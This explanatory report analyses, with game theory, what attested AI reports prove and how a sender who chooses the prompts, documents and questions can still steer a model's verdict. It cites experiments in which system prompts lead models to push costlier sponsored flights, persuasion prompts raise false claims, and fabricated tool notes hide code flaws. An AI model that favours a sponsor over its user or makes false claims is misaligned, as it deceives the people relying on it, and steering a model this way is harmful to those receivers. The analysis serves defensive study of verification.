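# Prompts, documents and context: what the sender of an attested AI report still controls

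## What does an attested AI report prove, and what does the sender still choose?

An attested AI report is a text from an AI model that comes with an attestation, a signed statement of which software produced the text. Outsiders can check this statement. Without it, someone who receives a "security review" with a well-known model's name on it has only the sender's word that the model wrote it and that nobody changed it afterwards. A valid attestation provides evidence for both claims from the hardware on which the model ran.

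The sender is whoever has a report produced, passes it on, and gains from how the reader acts on it. The receiver is whoever reads the report and decides what to do. The two often want different things. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes attested reports for public research funding, where a rejected applicant may want proof that the agency used the model and scoring rules it had announced.

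An attestation can prove which model wrote a report but still leave the sender free to choose what to tell the model, which documents to give it and what question to ask.

### A vendor, a buyer and a security report

A software vendor wants to sell its product to a company. The buyer cannot inspect the code, so the vendor hands over an AI-written security report that ends in "pass" or "fail". Before anyone reads it, both sides think the software is secure with probability 0.3. The buyer considers approving insecure software as bad as rejecting secure software, so she approves if she thinks the software is at least 50% likely to be secure. The vendor wants approval whether or not the software is secure. Economists say a sender has transparent motives when it wants the same action from the receiver whatever the truth is.

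The numbers come from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), where the sender is a prosecutor rather than a vendor, and the receiver is a judge rather than a buyer. The judge is fully rational and knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to sway her. Kamenica and Gentzkow ask whether the prosecutor can still gain from it.

With no report at all, the buyer stays at 0.3 and never approves. With a report that always reveals the truth, she approves exactly when the software is secure, so with probability 0.3. The vendor can do better with a laxer test, one that passes all secure software and some insecure software too. Call the chance that insecure software passes q. By Bayes' rule, the buyer's belief after a pass is

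P(secure | pass) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q).

This stays at 0.5 or above as long as q is at most 3/7. When q is exactly 3/7, the probability of a pass is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. The buyer is then indifferent after a pass, and she approves because the model assumes that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers. After a fail, she knows the software is insecure and rejects it, but this leaves the vendor no worse off, since she would have rejected it anyway.

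No test can give the vendor more than a 0.6 probability of approval. The buyer's beliefs after the possible results must average to the 0.3 she started with, and she approves only when her belief is at least 0.5, so she can approve at most 0.3/0.5 of the time.

The buyer gains nothing from the report. Under the vendor's best test, she correctly approves with probability 0.3 and correctly rejects with probability 0.4, so she is right 70 percent of the time. She would be right just as often if she ignored the report and rejected everything.

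### What commitment adds

The figure of 0.6 depends on the strong assumption that the vendor chooses the test in advance, the buyer sees which test it is, and the vendor can neither change nor hide the result. This ability to fix beforehand how the state of the world turns into messages is called commitment power. Kamenica and Gentzkow give real examples that come close to it. American law requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and the major medical journals accept a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication gives the sender a larger gain, so 0.6 is the most the vendor can achieve under any rules.

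If the vendor makes no commitment and simply types the report, the report is cheap talk, meaning a message that is free to send and that nothing ties to the truth. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's gives only coarse information, in effect naming a range in which the truth lies. Some information still gets through because their interests partly align.

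The vendor's and buyer's interests are not aligned enough even for that. Suppose the buyer approved whenever she read "pass". A vendor with insecure software would then also write "pass", so the word would carry no information. The buyer would be back at 0.3 and should reject. The only stable outcome is that she ignores the report, which game theorists call a babbling equilibrium. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, gives the general rule that if the sender always wants the receiver to take the same one of two actions, every equilibrium is uninformative. The lecture also defines the sender's "value of commitment" as the best payoff with commitment minus the best payoff from cheap talk, which for the vendor is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6.

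So the vendor also has a reason to want a report that the buyer can believe, and attestation seems like a way to get one. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) separates three elements of commitment that the standard model combines: the receiver knows how the sender gathered the information, the sender discloses all of it, and the sender cannot fake or misreport a result. Attestation helps most with the third, because the signature is no longer valid if the vendor edits the model's text. It helps partly with the first, because the buyer learns which model did the review but not what the model was given to read. By itself, it does nothing to ensure full disclosure, since a vendor can have the report produced several times and show only one version.

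### How attestation works

Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, which is an isolated part of a processor. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on services that relay requests to AI models, even the host machine's operating system cannot read or modify what runs inside. Because isolation alone doesn't show an outsider which program is running, the hardware also has to identify the program.

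1. As the TEE starts, the hardware computes a hash of the code and configuration it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that comes out differently if even one byte changes, and this particular hash is the measurement. In practice it often builds up in layers. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, the internet engineers' reference document on attestation, describe a boot sequence in which each stage measures the next one before starting it.
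2. The receiver, or a checking service acting for the receiver, sends a nonce, which is a fresh random number that nobody has used before.
3. The hardware signs a document containing the measurement and the nonce. The signing key traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The receiver checks three things, which Bicakci lists: that the signature is valid under the manufacturer's certificates, that the measurement matches a reference value the receiver trusts, and that the nonce is fresh. Without the nonce, an operator could replay an old attestation from a day when the machine really did run the approved software.

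The comparison with a reference value is only as reliable as the reference. Some providers publish source code that anyone can rebuild, so a customer can compute the expected measurement independently. Even then, the comparison establishes "code identity, not benignity", as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* puts it. The receiver learns which code ran and still has to judge whether that code is harmless.

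These steps establish that a machine started up with certain software, but they do not yet connect that software to a particular report. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) distinguishes ordinary remote attestation, which certifies the installed software but gives no guarantee about what the device computes later, from a "proof of execution", which also covers the input and output of a specific computation.

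*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to make the connection. It represents a computation as r = f(x, s), where f is a public program, x a public input, s an optional secret input and r the result. The measurement covers f. The program f then computes a hash of x and r and places it in the signed document, which has room for extra data. Anyone who has x and r can recompute the hash and compare it with the one in the document. The team tested the system by changing a line of the measured code (10 attempts), a random byte of the attestation (100 attempts) and the text of the response (100 attempts). The verifier detected the change in all 210 attempts.

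A nonce suits a live exchange, but the buyer may receive her report a week after the model wrote it. In Bicakci's design, the TEE therefore generates a signing key when it starts, and the attestation authenticates the key. The TEE uses the key to sign a bundle containing the report, hashes of the submission and of the full model input, and a timestamp from an outside authority.

All of this assumes that the hardware is sound. *TrustMee* (2026), a paper on checking attestations, explicitly assumes that nobody can get the TEE to sign false measurements. Biderman, Narayan and Ré, who built a private chat system on TEEs, say in *Mind the Trust Gap* that they trust the chip makers and their firmware. The assumption has failed in practice, most visibly in October 2025, when an attack extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk. From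 here on, this report assumes that the hardware and its maker's keys are sound, because the problem with inputs remains even if they are.

### What the model reads before it answers

In the system that Jin and colleagues built, the f in r = f(x, s) is a wrapper around a guardrail, a filter that checks an AI agent's behaviour, and s is the developer's private agent, including its system prompt. The agent enters the TEE after the measurement, so a user can verify that the guardrail ran but learns nothing about the instructions the agent was following. The developers wanted this because the prompt is a trade secret. The team warns against treating a valid proof as proof of safety.

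A language model's answer depends on all the text it receives before it starts writing, and that text usually comes from several places. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper on private AI services, notes that some of it may come from storage, a cache or external sources. In retrieval, for example, software searches a collection of documents and pastes the best matches into the model's input. The table lists the main channels through which text reaches the model for the vendor's report, and whether a typical measurement covers them.

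| Input | What it could be in the vendor's case | Does a typical measurement cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions) | "Assess the product against the vendor's own checklist" | Usually not; yes if the designers build it into the measured software |
| Template variables (blanks in a prompt that software fills in for each run) | Product name, version, a description of its intended use | No, even where the template itself is covered |
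| Memory and earlier turns | A previous exchange in which the vendor explained a flaw away | No |
| Retrieved passages | Extracts from the vendor's own documentation | No |
| Tool results | The output of a code scanner or a web search | No, though the code that calls the tool may be |
| The user's question and files | "List the product's security strengths and give a verdict" | No |
| Sampling settings (such as temperature, which sets how random the wording is) | A high temperature, so that repeated runs give different verdicts | Only if the measured configuration fixes them |

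The right-hand column reflects what current services publish. *Remote Attestation*, from the commercial AI provider Cohere, lists the firmware, the operating system kernel, the inference software, the container policy and the state of the graphics processor, but not prompts. *Attestation Architecture*, from another provider, Tinfoil, describes a similar set. Tinfoil's model weights load too late for the processor to measure them, so the enclave checks them against a hash in a measured configuration file and rejects any that differ. Customers can also attach storage that persists between sessions, but Tinfoil says the data in it is not part of the measurement.

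Andrew Miller runs a public registry, *Is private inference real yet?*, that tests such services every day. In May 2026 its columns covered the nonce, the processor's signature, the encryption keys, the graphics processor, the code hash and the machine behind the gateway, but not prompts or documents. The checks are still useful. On 5 May 2026 client software detected that a service had silently substituted a Qwen model for the DeepSeek model the user had requested.

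Attestation can also cover less than the table suggests. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* describes an audit of one service, which found that even the serving software and the model weights were outside the measured claims. Someone receiving a report from that service could not be sure which model wrote it, let alone what input the model had been given.

The measurements stop where they do mostly because these services exist to protect the person typing the prompt from the company running the machine. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* treats the end user as an authorised party who supplies the prompts and files. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open design for private AI services, defends against cloud operators who try to read user data but leaves prompt injection (planting instructions in a model's input) out of scope. That is sensible if the user is the one at risk, but in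 the buyer's case the vendor types the prompt.

Measured software can cover more than this. Bicakci's measurement includes the scoring rubric and the prompt template, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a single signature that covers the system prompt, the participants' inputs, the model and the output. Tools called oracles can also prove which website a piece of data came from. But a signature does not cover inputs that were left out of it. *AEX* (2026), a scheme that signs both the request to an AI service and the reply, does not rule out hidden prompts or retrieval, because the service can add text to a request after it arrives.

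### Two steps from the facts to the verdict

It helps to break the vendor's report into two steps. In the first, the sender turns facts into inputs. The vendor knows things about its software, such as an old test log that shows a weakness in the login module, and decides which of them reach the model, in what words and under what question. In the second step, the attested model turns those inputs into a report. Written as probabilities, with the sum running over all the inputs the vendor might supply:

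P(pass | facts) = Σ P(inputs | facts) × P(pass | inputs).

Attesting the model fixes the second factor. The buyer can find out how this model responds to any input, for instance by running it herself, and she knows the vendor has not tampered with its answer. But the vendor still chooses the first factor, after it has seen the facts. The figure of 0.6 requires the vendor to commit to the whole product, from the facts to the verdict, and attesting the model alone does not establish that commitment.

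The vendor has to get the verdict from a model it does not control rather than writing its own, so this is not cheap talk either. Wolitzky mentions a variant that fits quite closely, mediated communication, in which the sender commits to the design of a channel and then chooses what to put into it.

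## Is a report informative when only the model is attested?

If the vendor can secretly supply any input at no cost, a "pass" from an attested model gives the buyer no information she can act on. The vendor loses too, because the buyer never approves. This result depends on a few assumptions, and it weakens when the buyer only suspects that the vendor controls the inputs.

### The model and the choice of inputs

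The argument needs short names for the two steps from the facts to the verdict. Let f(x) be the probability that the attested model answers "pass" when its whole input is x. Let s be the vendor's rule for choosing inputs (not a secret input, as in Jin and colleagues' notation), so that s(x | secure) is the probability that the vendor supplies x when its software is secure. Then

P(pass | secure) = Σ s(x | secure) f(x),

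and the formula for insecure software has the same form. The truth about the software enters only through s. The model reads text about the software, and the same text gets the same f(x) whether or not the software is secure. So the report can inform the buyer only if a vendor with secure software supplies different inputs from a vendor with insecure software.

Now suppose some input x* always passes, so f(x*) = 1. It might be clean code from a different product, with a flattering question. Suppose also that the vendor can use x* whatever the truth is, with no expense or effort and without the buyer noticing.

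The vendor can then choose the verdict, as it could when it typed the verdict itself. If a pass made the buyer more likely to approve, the vendor would supply x* whether or not its software was secure. Every report would be a pass, so her belief would stay at 0.3 and she would reject.

The same reasoning rules out an arrangement in which the buyer approves only after a "fail", so she must treat both verdicts alike. She can't approve after both, because her beliefs average to 0.3 and approval needs at least 0.5, so she always rejects. Since she ignores the report, the vendor loses nothing by choosing honest inputs and might do so. But if honest inputs made a pass convincing, she would start approving after a pass, and the vendor would switch to x*.

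The result is familiar in the economics of testing. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) remark in *Test Design under Falsification* that no test is informative when falsifying its inputs is free and undetected.

### What the argument assumes

The argument assumed that the vendor can lead the model to any verdict, but a weaker assumption is enough. Suppose the most persuasive input gets a pass only 70 percent of the time. Vendors with secure and insecure software would both use it and pass with probability 0.7, so the buyer's estimate would stay at 0.3 after a pass. A pass is uninformative because both vendors have the same best input. A model that is hard to lead therefore helps the buyer only if it is harder to lead for vendors with insecure software, for example because it tests the code that the vendor will ship. How easily prompts sway current models is an empirical question.

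Free inputs matter more. These are inputs that the vendor can supply just as easily whether its software is secure or insecure, with no risk of detection. Signing the input does not change this by itself. If a vendor could have supplied the same signed text in either case, the buyer learns which text the vendor chose but nothing about the software. To be useful, binding has to tie the input to something that differs between secure and insecure software, such as the real code.

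Many real inputs are partly checkable. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studies such cases with a game called MixTalk. An AI sender mixes checkable and uncheckable claims, an AI receiver has a limited budget for checking, and the sender is penalized when a perfectly reliable check contradicts one of its claims. Five models played against each other in simulated recruitment, insurance claims and used-car listings. Models that did well as senders often did worse as receivers, and changing what the receiver could verify shifted the senders between fabrication, exaggeration and omission. So an input that is hard to fake gives the receiver some usable evidence, though it does not make the sender honest.

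The last assumption is transparent motives, and the argument also relies on the buyer having only two options. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) shows why the number of options matters. A think tank advises a lawmaker who can keep the status quo or pass one of two reforms. One reform is good and the other is bad, with equal odds on which is which. The think tank values the status quo at 0, reform 1 at 1 and reform 2 at 2, regardless of which reform is good. The lawmaker passes a reform only if he is at least 75 percent sure it is good.

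Some information gets through. The think tank always recommends reform 2 when it is the good one, and a third of the time when it is not. After that recommendation, the lawmaker is exactly 75 percent sure that reform 2 is good and passes it half the time. The think tank's expected payoff is then 1, the same as it gets from recommending reform 1, which the lawmaker always passes when recommended, so it gains nothing by lying. The vendor's buyer has no option like reform 1, a second-best outcome that the vendor would accept if it were certain.

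### Would a better model help?

Could a sufficiently careful model restore the information, perhaps by adding noise or discounting glowing inputs? *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (Corrao and Dai, 2023) studies almost exactly this question. Its mediator, which could be an algorithm, commits to a rule but cannot check what the sender tells it.

Let μ be the buyer's belief after she reads the report, and v the probability that she then approves. Corrao and Dai prove that the mediator can achieve only outcomes in which beliefs and the sender's payoff are uncorrelated, which for the vendor means

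E[(μ − 0.3) v] = 0.

Favourable beliefs cannot come with higher payoffs on average, because a vendor with insecure software would then submit whatever a vendor with secure software submits. The average of v(μ − 0.3) therefore cannot be positive. The vendor's payoff v can be above zero only when μ is at least 0.5, which makes μ − 0.3 positive, so no outcome contributes a negative amount to the average. The average must then be zero, which requires v to be zero in every outcome. As long as the vendor can choose the inputs freely, no choice of f gets it a single approval, however capable the model is.

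Noise can help when the sender doesn't want receivers to hold certain strong beliefs. Corrao and Dai describe a seller on a platform with three potential buyers, two who want one type of product and one who wants another. All three buy if they are uncertain enough about the product's type, but clear news drives away one group or the other. If the probability of the second type is 0.2, their formulas give average sales of 2 with cheap talk, about 2.33 when the platform passes on the seller's unverified statements through a noisy rule, and 2.6 when the platform can verify the type. Under the noisy rule, the platform sometimes sends a message that drives away customers, and this makes the messages that favor the seller believable.

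Even there, a mediator that cannot verify its inputs achieves strictly less than a verified test. Corrao and Dai prove that, under transparent motives, this is true whenever commitment to a verified test beats cheap talk.

### What the vendor loses

Suppose now that the vendor supplies honest inputs, meaning the real code, the full documentation and a neutral question. Suppose that on such inputs the model passes secure software with probability 0.95 and insecure software with probability 0.10. A pass then occurs with probability

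0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.285 + 0.07 = 0.355,

and the buyer's belief after a pass is 0.285 / 0.355, or about 0.80. She approves after a pass and rejects after a fail, which leaves her belief at about 0.02. She makes the right decision with probability 0.285 + 0.63 = 0.915, compared with 0.70 if she ignores the report.

With free inputs, the buyer's belief stays at 0.3 and she approves nothing. The vendor's chance of approval falls from 0.355 to zero, so it gains from binding its inputs if the buyer can check that it has done so. Even a vendor that knows its software is insecure gains, because binding gives it a 10 percent chance of approval instead of none.

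Kamenica and Lin (2024) show in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* that, with finitely many states and actions and outside knife-edge cases, a sender gains nothing from commitment exactly when some optimal experiment is partitional, meaning that each state always produces a single message. The vendor's ideal test from the first section passes insecure software 3/7 of the time, so the same state can produce different messages and the vendor benefits from commitment.

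The vendor cannot make its whole experiment verifiable. Arieli and Stewart prove that a sender with transparent motives can reach the full persuasion payoff even if it gathers information in private and hides some of the results, as long as it can always run at least one experiment and cannot fake what it shows. In their model, the receiver sees the design and result of each disclosed experiment. The vendor's experiment consists of s and f together, but attestation shows the buyer only f.

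### When the buyer is unsure whether the inputs are bound

In practice the buyer may have some evidence about the inputs but not be certain. Let λ be the probability, in her view, that the inputs are unbound and the vendor used x*. With probability 1 − λ the inputs were honest. Then

P(pass | secure) = 0.95(1 − λ) + λ = 0.95 + 0.05λ

P(pass | insecure) = 0.10(1 − λ) + λ = 0.10 + 0.90λ.

She approves after a pass if secure software accounts for at least half of all passes:

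0.3(0.95 + 0.05λ) ≥ 0.7(0.10 + 0.90λ)

0.285 + 0.015λ ≥ 0.07 + 0.63λ

0.215 ≥ 0.615λ

λ ≤ 0.35 (approximately).

If she thinks there is more than about a 35 percent chance that the inputs are unbound, a pass no longer persuades her. The table shows what happens above and below that threshold, assuming her estimate is accurate.

| λ | Belief after a pass | Probability of approval | Probability that the buyer decides correctly |
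|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.355 | 0.915 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 0.4 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |

As λ rises, the report becomes steadily less valuable to the buyer until it is worthless. The vendor's chance of approval rises to about 0.58 and then drops to zero. So although the vendor wants to bind its inputs, it prefers to leave some doubt, because a little manipulation makes a strict model more lenient while the buyer still approves after a pass.

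The calculation assumes that unbound inputs are equally likely for secure and insecure software, but a vendor with insecure software has more reason to leave its inputs unbound. If only vendors with insecure software manipulated their inputs, the condition would become 0.285 ≥ 0.07 + 0.63λ, where λ is now the share of those vendors that do so. The threshold would change only slightly, to 0.34, because secure software passes nearly every time even without manipulation.

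*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies this kind of doubt in general. A sender announces an official reporting procedure. With some probability the institution follows it, and otherwise the sender sees the truth and picks the message. The model reduces to Bayesian persuasion if the institution always follows the procedure and to cheap talk if it never does. For the vendor, supplying x* has the same effect as picking the message.

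In their model, the sender can also redesign the official procedure to offset the receiver's doubts. A vendor that could do this would announce a stricter test as λ grew. If the test passes all secure software and a fraction q of insecure software, the overall pass rate for insecure software is λ + (1 − λ)q, and the buyer accepts any rate up to 3/7. The vendor could therefore keep its best possible approval rate of 0.6 until λ reached 3/7, about 0.43, after which the approval rate would drop straight to zero. Lipnowski and colleagues call such a drop a collapse of trust and prove that one occurs at some prior belief and some level of credibility whenever the sender can benefit from persuasion.

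Doubt can also help the receiver, an effect they call productive mistrust. In their example, a country's leader has the central bank write a report to persuade a firm to invest. The firm can invest 2, 1 or 0, and the economy is equally likely to be good or bad. If the bank is fully independent, the leader commissions a vague report, and the firm invests 1.5 on average and earns an expected profit of 1/4, no more than it would without the report. If the bank is independent only two-thirds of the time, the leader has to commission a report that fully reveals the state of the economy, because otherwise good news would not be believable. Average investment falls to 4/3, but the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. If the bank is any less independent, the report is useless and the firm invests 1.

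The vendor's buyer cannot gain this way. She would be right 70 percent of the time at every value of λ, even if the vendor redesigned its test. A buyer with a middle option, such as a small pilot, might do better.

*Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) gives a more reassuring result for small doubts. It adds a chance that the sender covertly manipulates an experiment's results after it has run. As that chance shrinks towards zero, the sender's payoff approaches the full persuasion payoff if all equilibria of the original game give the sender the same payoff. With finitely many states and actions, a sufficient condition is that every action the receiver might ever choose is her single best choice at some belief. The vendor's buyer meets this condition, since approval is strictly best at beliefs above 0.5 and rejection is strictly best below it.

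The condition can fail if the receiver has two options that are equally good for her but not for the sender. In the paper's example, a judge is indifferent between two sentences, and the prosecutor considers one of them worse than an acquittal. The prosecutor's payoff then depends on which sentence the judge picks.

### When the sender and receiver partly agree

Vendors rarely want approval regardless of how secure their software is. Suppose the report gives a security score, and the buyer decides how much access to give the software, from 0 to 1. She wants access to match the software's true security, ω, which is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range. The vendor wants access of ω + b, because it earns more from wider use but would lose the customer after a breach. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the access granted and the access it wants.

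If the vendor can lead the model to any score, choosing an input amounts to choosing a message, and the model of Crawford and Sobel applies. The vendor in effect reveals only which of several intervals contains ω, and the buyer responds with the midpoint of that interval. A vendor whose ω lies exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring responses, so its ideal, ω + b, must lie halfway between them. It follows that each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. The intervals must also fit between 0 and 1, which limits their number to

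−1/2 + 1/2 × √(1 + 2/b), rounded up.

With b = 0.04 there can be four intervals, with boundaries at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51. With b = 0.12 there can be only two, and the buyer learns only whether ω is above or below 0.26. An attested score of 0.9 would mean "above 0.26", and she would grant access of 0.63. Once b reaches 0.25, the buyer learns nothing from the report. Crawford and Sobel also show, under further assumptions, that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar, provided they settle on the equilibrium with the most intervals.

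Lipnowski and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Min that in this example any chance of commitment, however small, makes both sides strictly better off than they would be without it. But in the yes-or-no case, a small chance that the inputs are bound achieves nothing, because λ is still above 0.35.

### Are AI advisors a case of cheap talk?

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) argues that Crawford and Sobel's model is a better starting point for studying AI advisors than persuasion. An AI advisor usually speaks after it has seen the relevant information, and it cannot bind itself to a policy that outsiders can verify.

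Attestation weakens this argument for the model, but the argument still applies to the vendor, which has not committed to any rule for choosing inputs.

The same team tested eight AI models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, as senders in Crawford and Sobel's game. They gave the models the true state, the bias b and the payoff rule, and collected 39,569 messages. The models revealed far more than the theory predicts. At b = 0.12, their messages carried about 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. The typical message was the true state plus b, so a receiver who knows b can subtract it to recover the state. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff had a negligible effect.

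This gives the buyer little reassurance. The receiver in the test had already learned how each model's messages related to the truth, so the models would have gained nothing by being vague. The team says the results do not show what the models would do when vagueness would benefit them. In the vendor's case, even a frank model can be frank only about what the vendor gave it.

*The Compliance Gap* (2026), a paper on AI systems that promise to follow instructions and then don't, disagrees with the cheap-talk view. It argues that Bayesian persuasion better describes models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. Training fixes in advance how the model turns situations into text, and favours text that convinces people, so the paper treats the model's output as a designed signal rather than babble.

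For an attested report, the persuasion view fits f and the cheap-talk view fits s. Corrao and Dai's condition shows that s decides the outcome when the verdict is yes or no. If the vendor can choose s freely, it gets the cheap-talk payoff of zero, however f was trained.

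## How far do prompts and supplied documents move what current models report?

The case against unbound inputs depends on the assumption that some input x* gets a pass whether or not the software is secure. Early work made such inputs seem plausible. In 2023, Bhargava and colleagues found that a prompt of at most ten tokens (short pieces of text) could usually make a small language model produce whichever likely next token they chose. Choosing one token is far less than choosing the verdict of a whole report. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 are closer to the vendor's situation because they measure how much ordinary instructions, wording and documents change models' conclusions.

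The buyer can tolerate some influence. In the earlier example, honest inputs gave pass rates of 0.95 for secure software and 0.10 for insecure software. If the rate for secure software stays the same, a pass persuades her until the rate for insecure software exceeds 0.285 / 0.7, or about 0.41. The vendor's inputs would have to raise that rate by about 31 percentage points before the report became worthless to her, though a much smaller increase would be enough with a less accurate model.

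### Telling the model what the sender wants

A sender can influence a report most directly by writing their wishes into the system prompt. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok altered its answers, and researchers have since measured such effects under controlled conditions.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt suggested, but did not require, that the assistant favour certain airlines. When a user asked for a flight, the model could recommend either a sponsored flight or a non-sponsored one at about half the price. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. On average, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83 percent of the time, GPT-5.1 50 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus 28 percent.

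Two rewordings of the suggestion made no significant difference. Blunter instructions had less predictable effects. The team told the models to act only for the company, only for the customer, or for both equally, and most models shifted partly in the intended direction. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsor more than 90 percent of the time even when told to serve only the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus, without extended thinking, recommended the sponsor much less often under all three instructions. A vendor can't assume that a more forceful prompt will produce a more favourable report.

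The user's question can undo the system prompt's effect. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight experiment on ten open-weight models (which anyone can download) and two from OpenAI. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, in a request of about thirty tokens, the figure fell to 1.0 percent. For the two OpenAI models it fell from 53 percent to zero. But the vendor also writes the question, so this would help the buyer only if she could choose or check it.

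The exact percentages should be treated with some caution. When Maier and colleagues first rebuilt the experiment from its published description, they measured a sponsored rate of 4.7 percent instead of the expected 65 percent or so, because the AI model grading the answers reached its length limit before it could write its grade.

Stating a goal had much less effect in the cheap-talk benchmark by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, where models told to maximise their own payoff stayed almost as frank as before. A hint about strategy had more effect. When the prompt gave the number of intervals in the most informative equilibrium, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80 percent. Four models without built-in reasoning almost never did. At the smallest bias, the reasoning models' messages scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with the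 hint, on a scale where 1 means full revelation, compared with an average of 0.96 across models without the hint. So the reasoning models can be vague when a prompt shows them how, but they are mostly frank otherwise.

Prompts can also affect accuracy. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight persuasion prompts. A basic prompt to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points on a 100-point scale. A prompt that emphasised facts and evidence moved them by 10.60 points, 27 percent more.

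The facts-and-evidence prompt also made the models less accurate. With it, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. The errors seem to be a by-product of making more claims. Llama 3.1 405B made more false claims when the team told it to use made-up information, but it was no more persuasive.

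A buyer who saw an instruction to provide plenty of facts and evidence would probably not object. But a report is more like a single message than a conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-4o were 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written.

### Changing the wording but not the facts

A vendor may not need to state a preference. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied social scientists' use of models to label texts, for example by political position, for statistical analysis. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and five to seven reasonable prompts per task, then tested 2,361 hypotheses.

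A researcher who picked the right model and prompt could find a significant effect for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses where none existed. The researcher could also hide 98.1 percent of real effects and reverse the direction of 68.3 percent.

These figures overstate what the vendor could do, because they come from choosing among roughly 90 to 126 combinations of model and prompt for each task. A vendor with one attested model can vary only the prompt. Even limiting the choice to the seven best models lowered the first two figures to 69.7 and 68.1 percent. In Baumann and colleagues' analysis of what predicted wrong conclusions, the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1 percent of the explained variation, while the nature of the task accounted for 21 percent.

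This is reassuring about the average case, but the vendor needs only one prompt that works on its own product. Wrong conclusions were most common near the threshold of statistical significance, where the error rate approached 70 percent. If security reports show a similar pattern, wording matters most for software close to the line between pass and fail.

Questions that suggest their own answer can have larger effects. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave four open-weight models some evidence and a hint suggesting an answer, and varied how confident the hint sounded. When the evidence was neutral and the models committed to an answer, they gave the suggested one 58.6 percent of the time after a hedged hint and 81.8 percent after a confident one. With partial evidence, the figures were 29.5 and 53.2 percent. Better evidence made the models less likely to adopt the suggestion,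 but the confident hint still added more than 20 percentage points.

### Adding, removing and reordering documents

The experiment closest to the vendor's report is in *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026). They took 916 pairs of C or C++ functions, each with a vulnerable version and its repair, and asked models to judge whether each function was safe. The models saw the code, usually with notes from an automated analysis tool. Some notes were true, while others were fabricated to describe a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or an existing check as missing (a false alarm).

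True notes raised accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. False assurances lowered it substantially in several models, while false alarms never lowered it significantly. With deepseek-chat, false alarms even raised the share of repaired functions it judged correctly from 67 to 79 percent, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. An assurance, by contrast, gave it a reason to stop searching. The table compares both types of note in five models.

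| Model | Change in share of real flaws found, false assurances versus true notes | Answers that disputed a false alarm | Answers that disputed a false assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| kimi-k3 | −19 points | 61% | 24% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | −14 points (not significant) | 26% | 7% |
| deepseek-chat | −11 points | 80% | 28% |
| qwen-plus | −1 point (not significant) | 36% | 45% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | +4 points (not significant) | 49% | 14% |

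Qwen-plus seemed immune here, but on a later set of functions false assurances cut its detection rate from 89 to 78 percent.

All of these drops are smaller than the 31 points in the buyer's example, but that example assumed an unusually accurate model. With true notes, deepseek-chat cleared 67 percent of the repaired functions and 25 percent of the vulnerable ones. If a function were secure with probability 0.3, a pass would raise the buyer's belief to

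0.3 × 0.67 / (0.3 × 0.67 + 0.7 × 0.25) ≈ 0.53,

which is just enough for her to approve. False assurances about the vulnerable functions raise their pass rate to 36 percent, and her belief after a pass falls to about 0.44. An 11-point shift is then enough to make the report useless.

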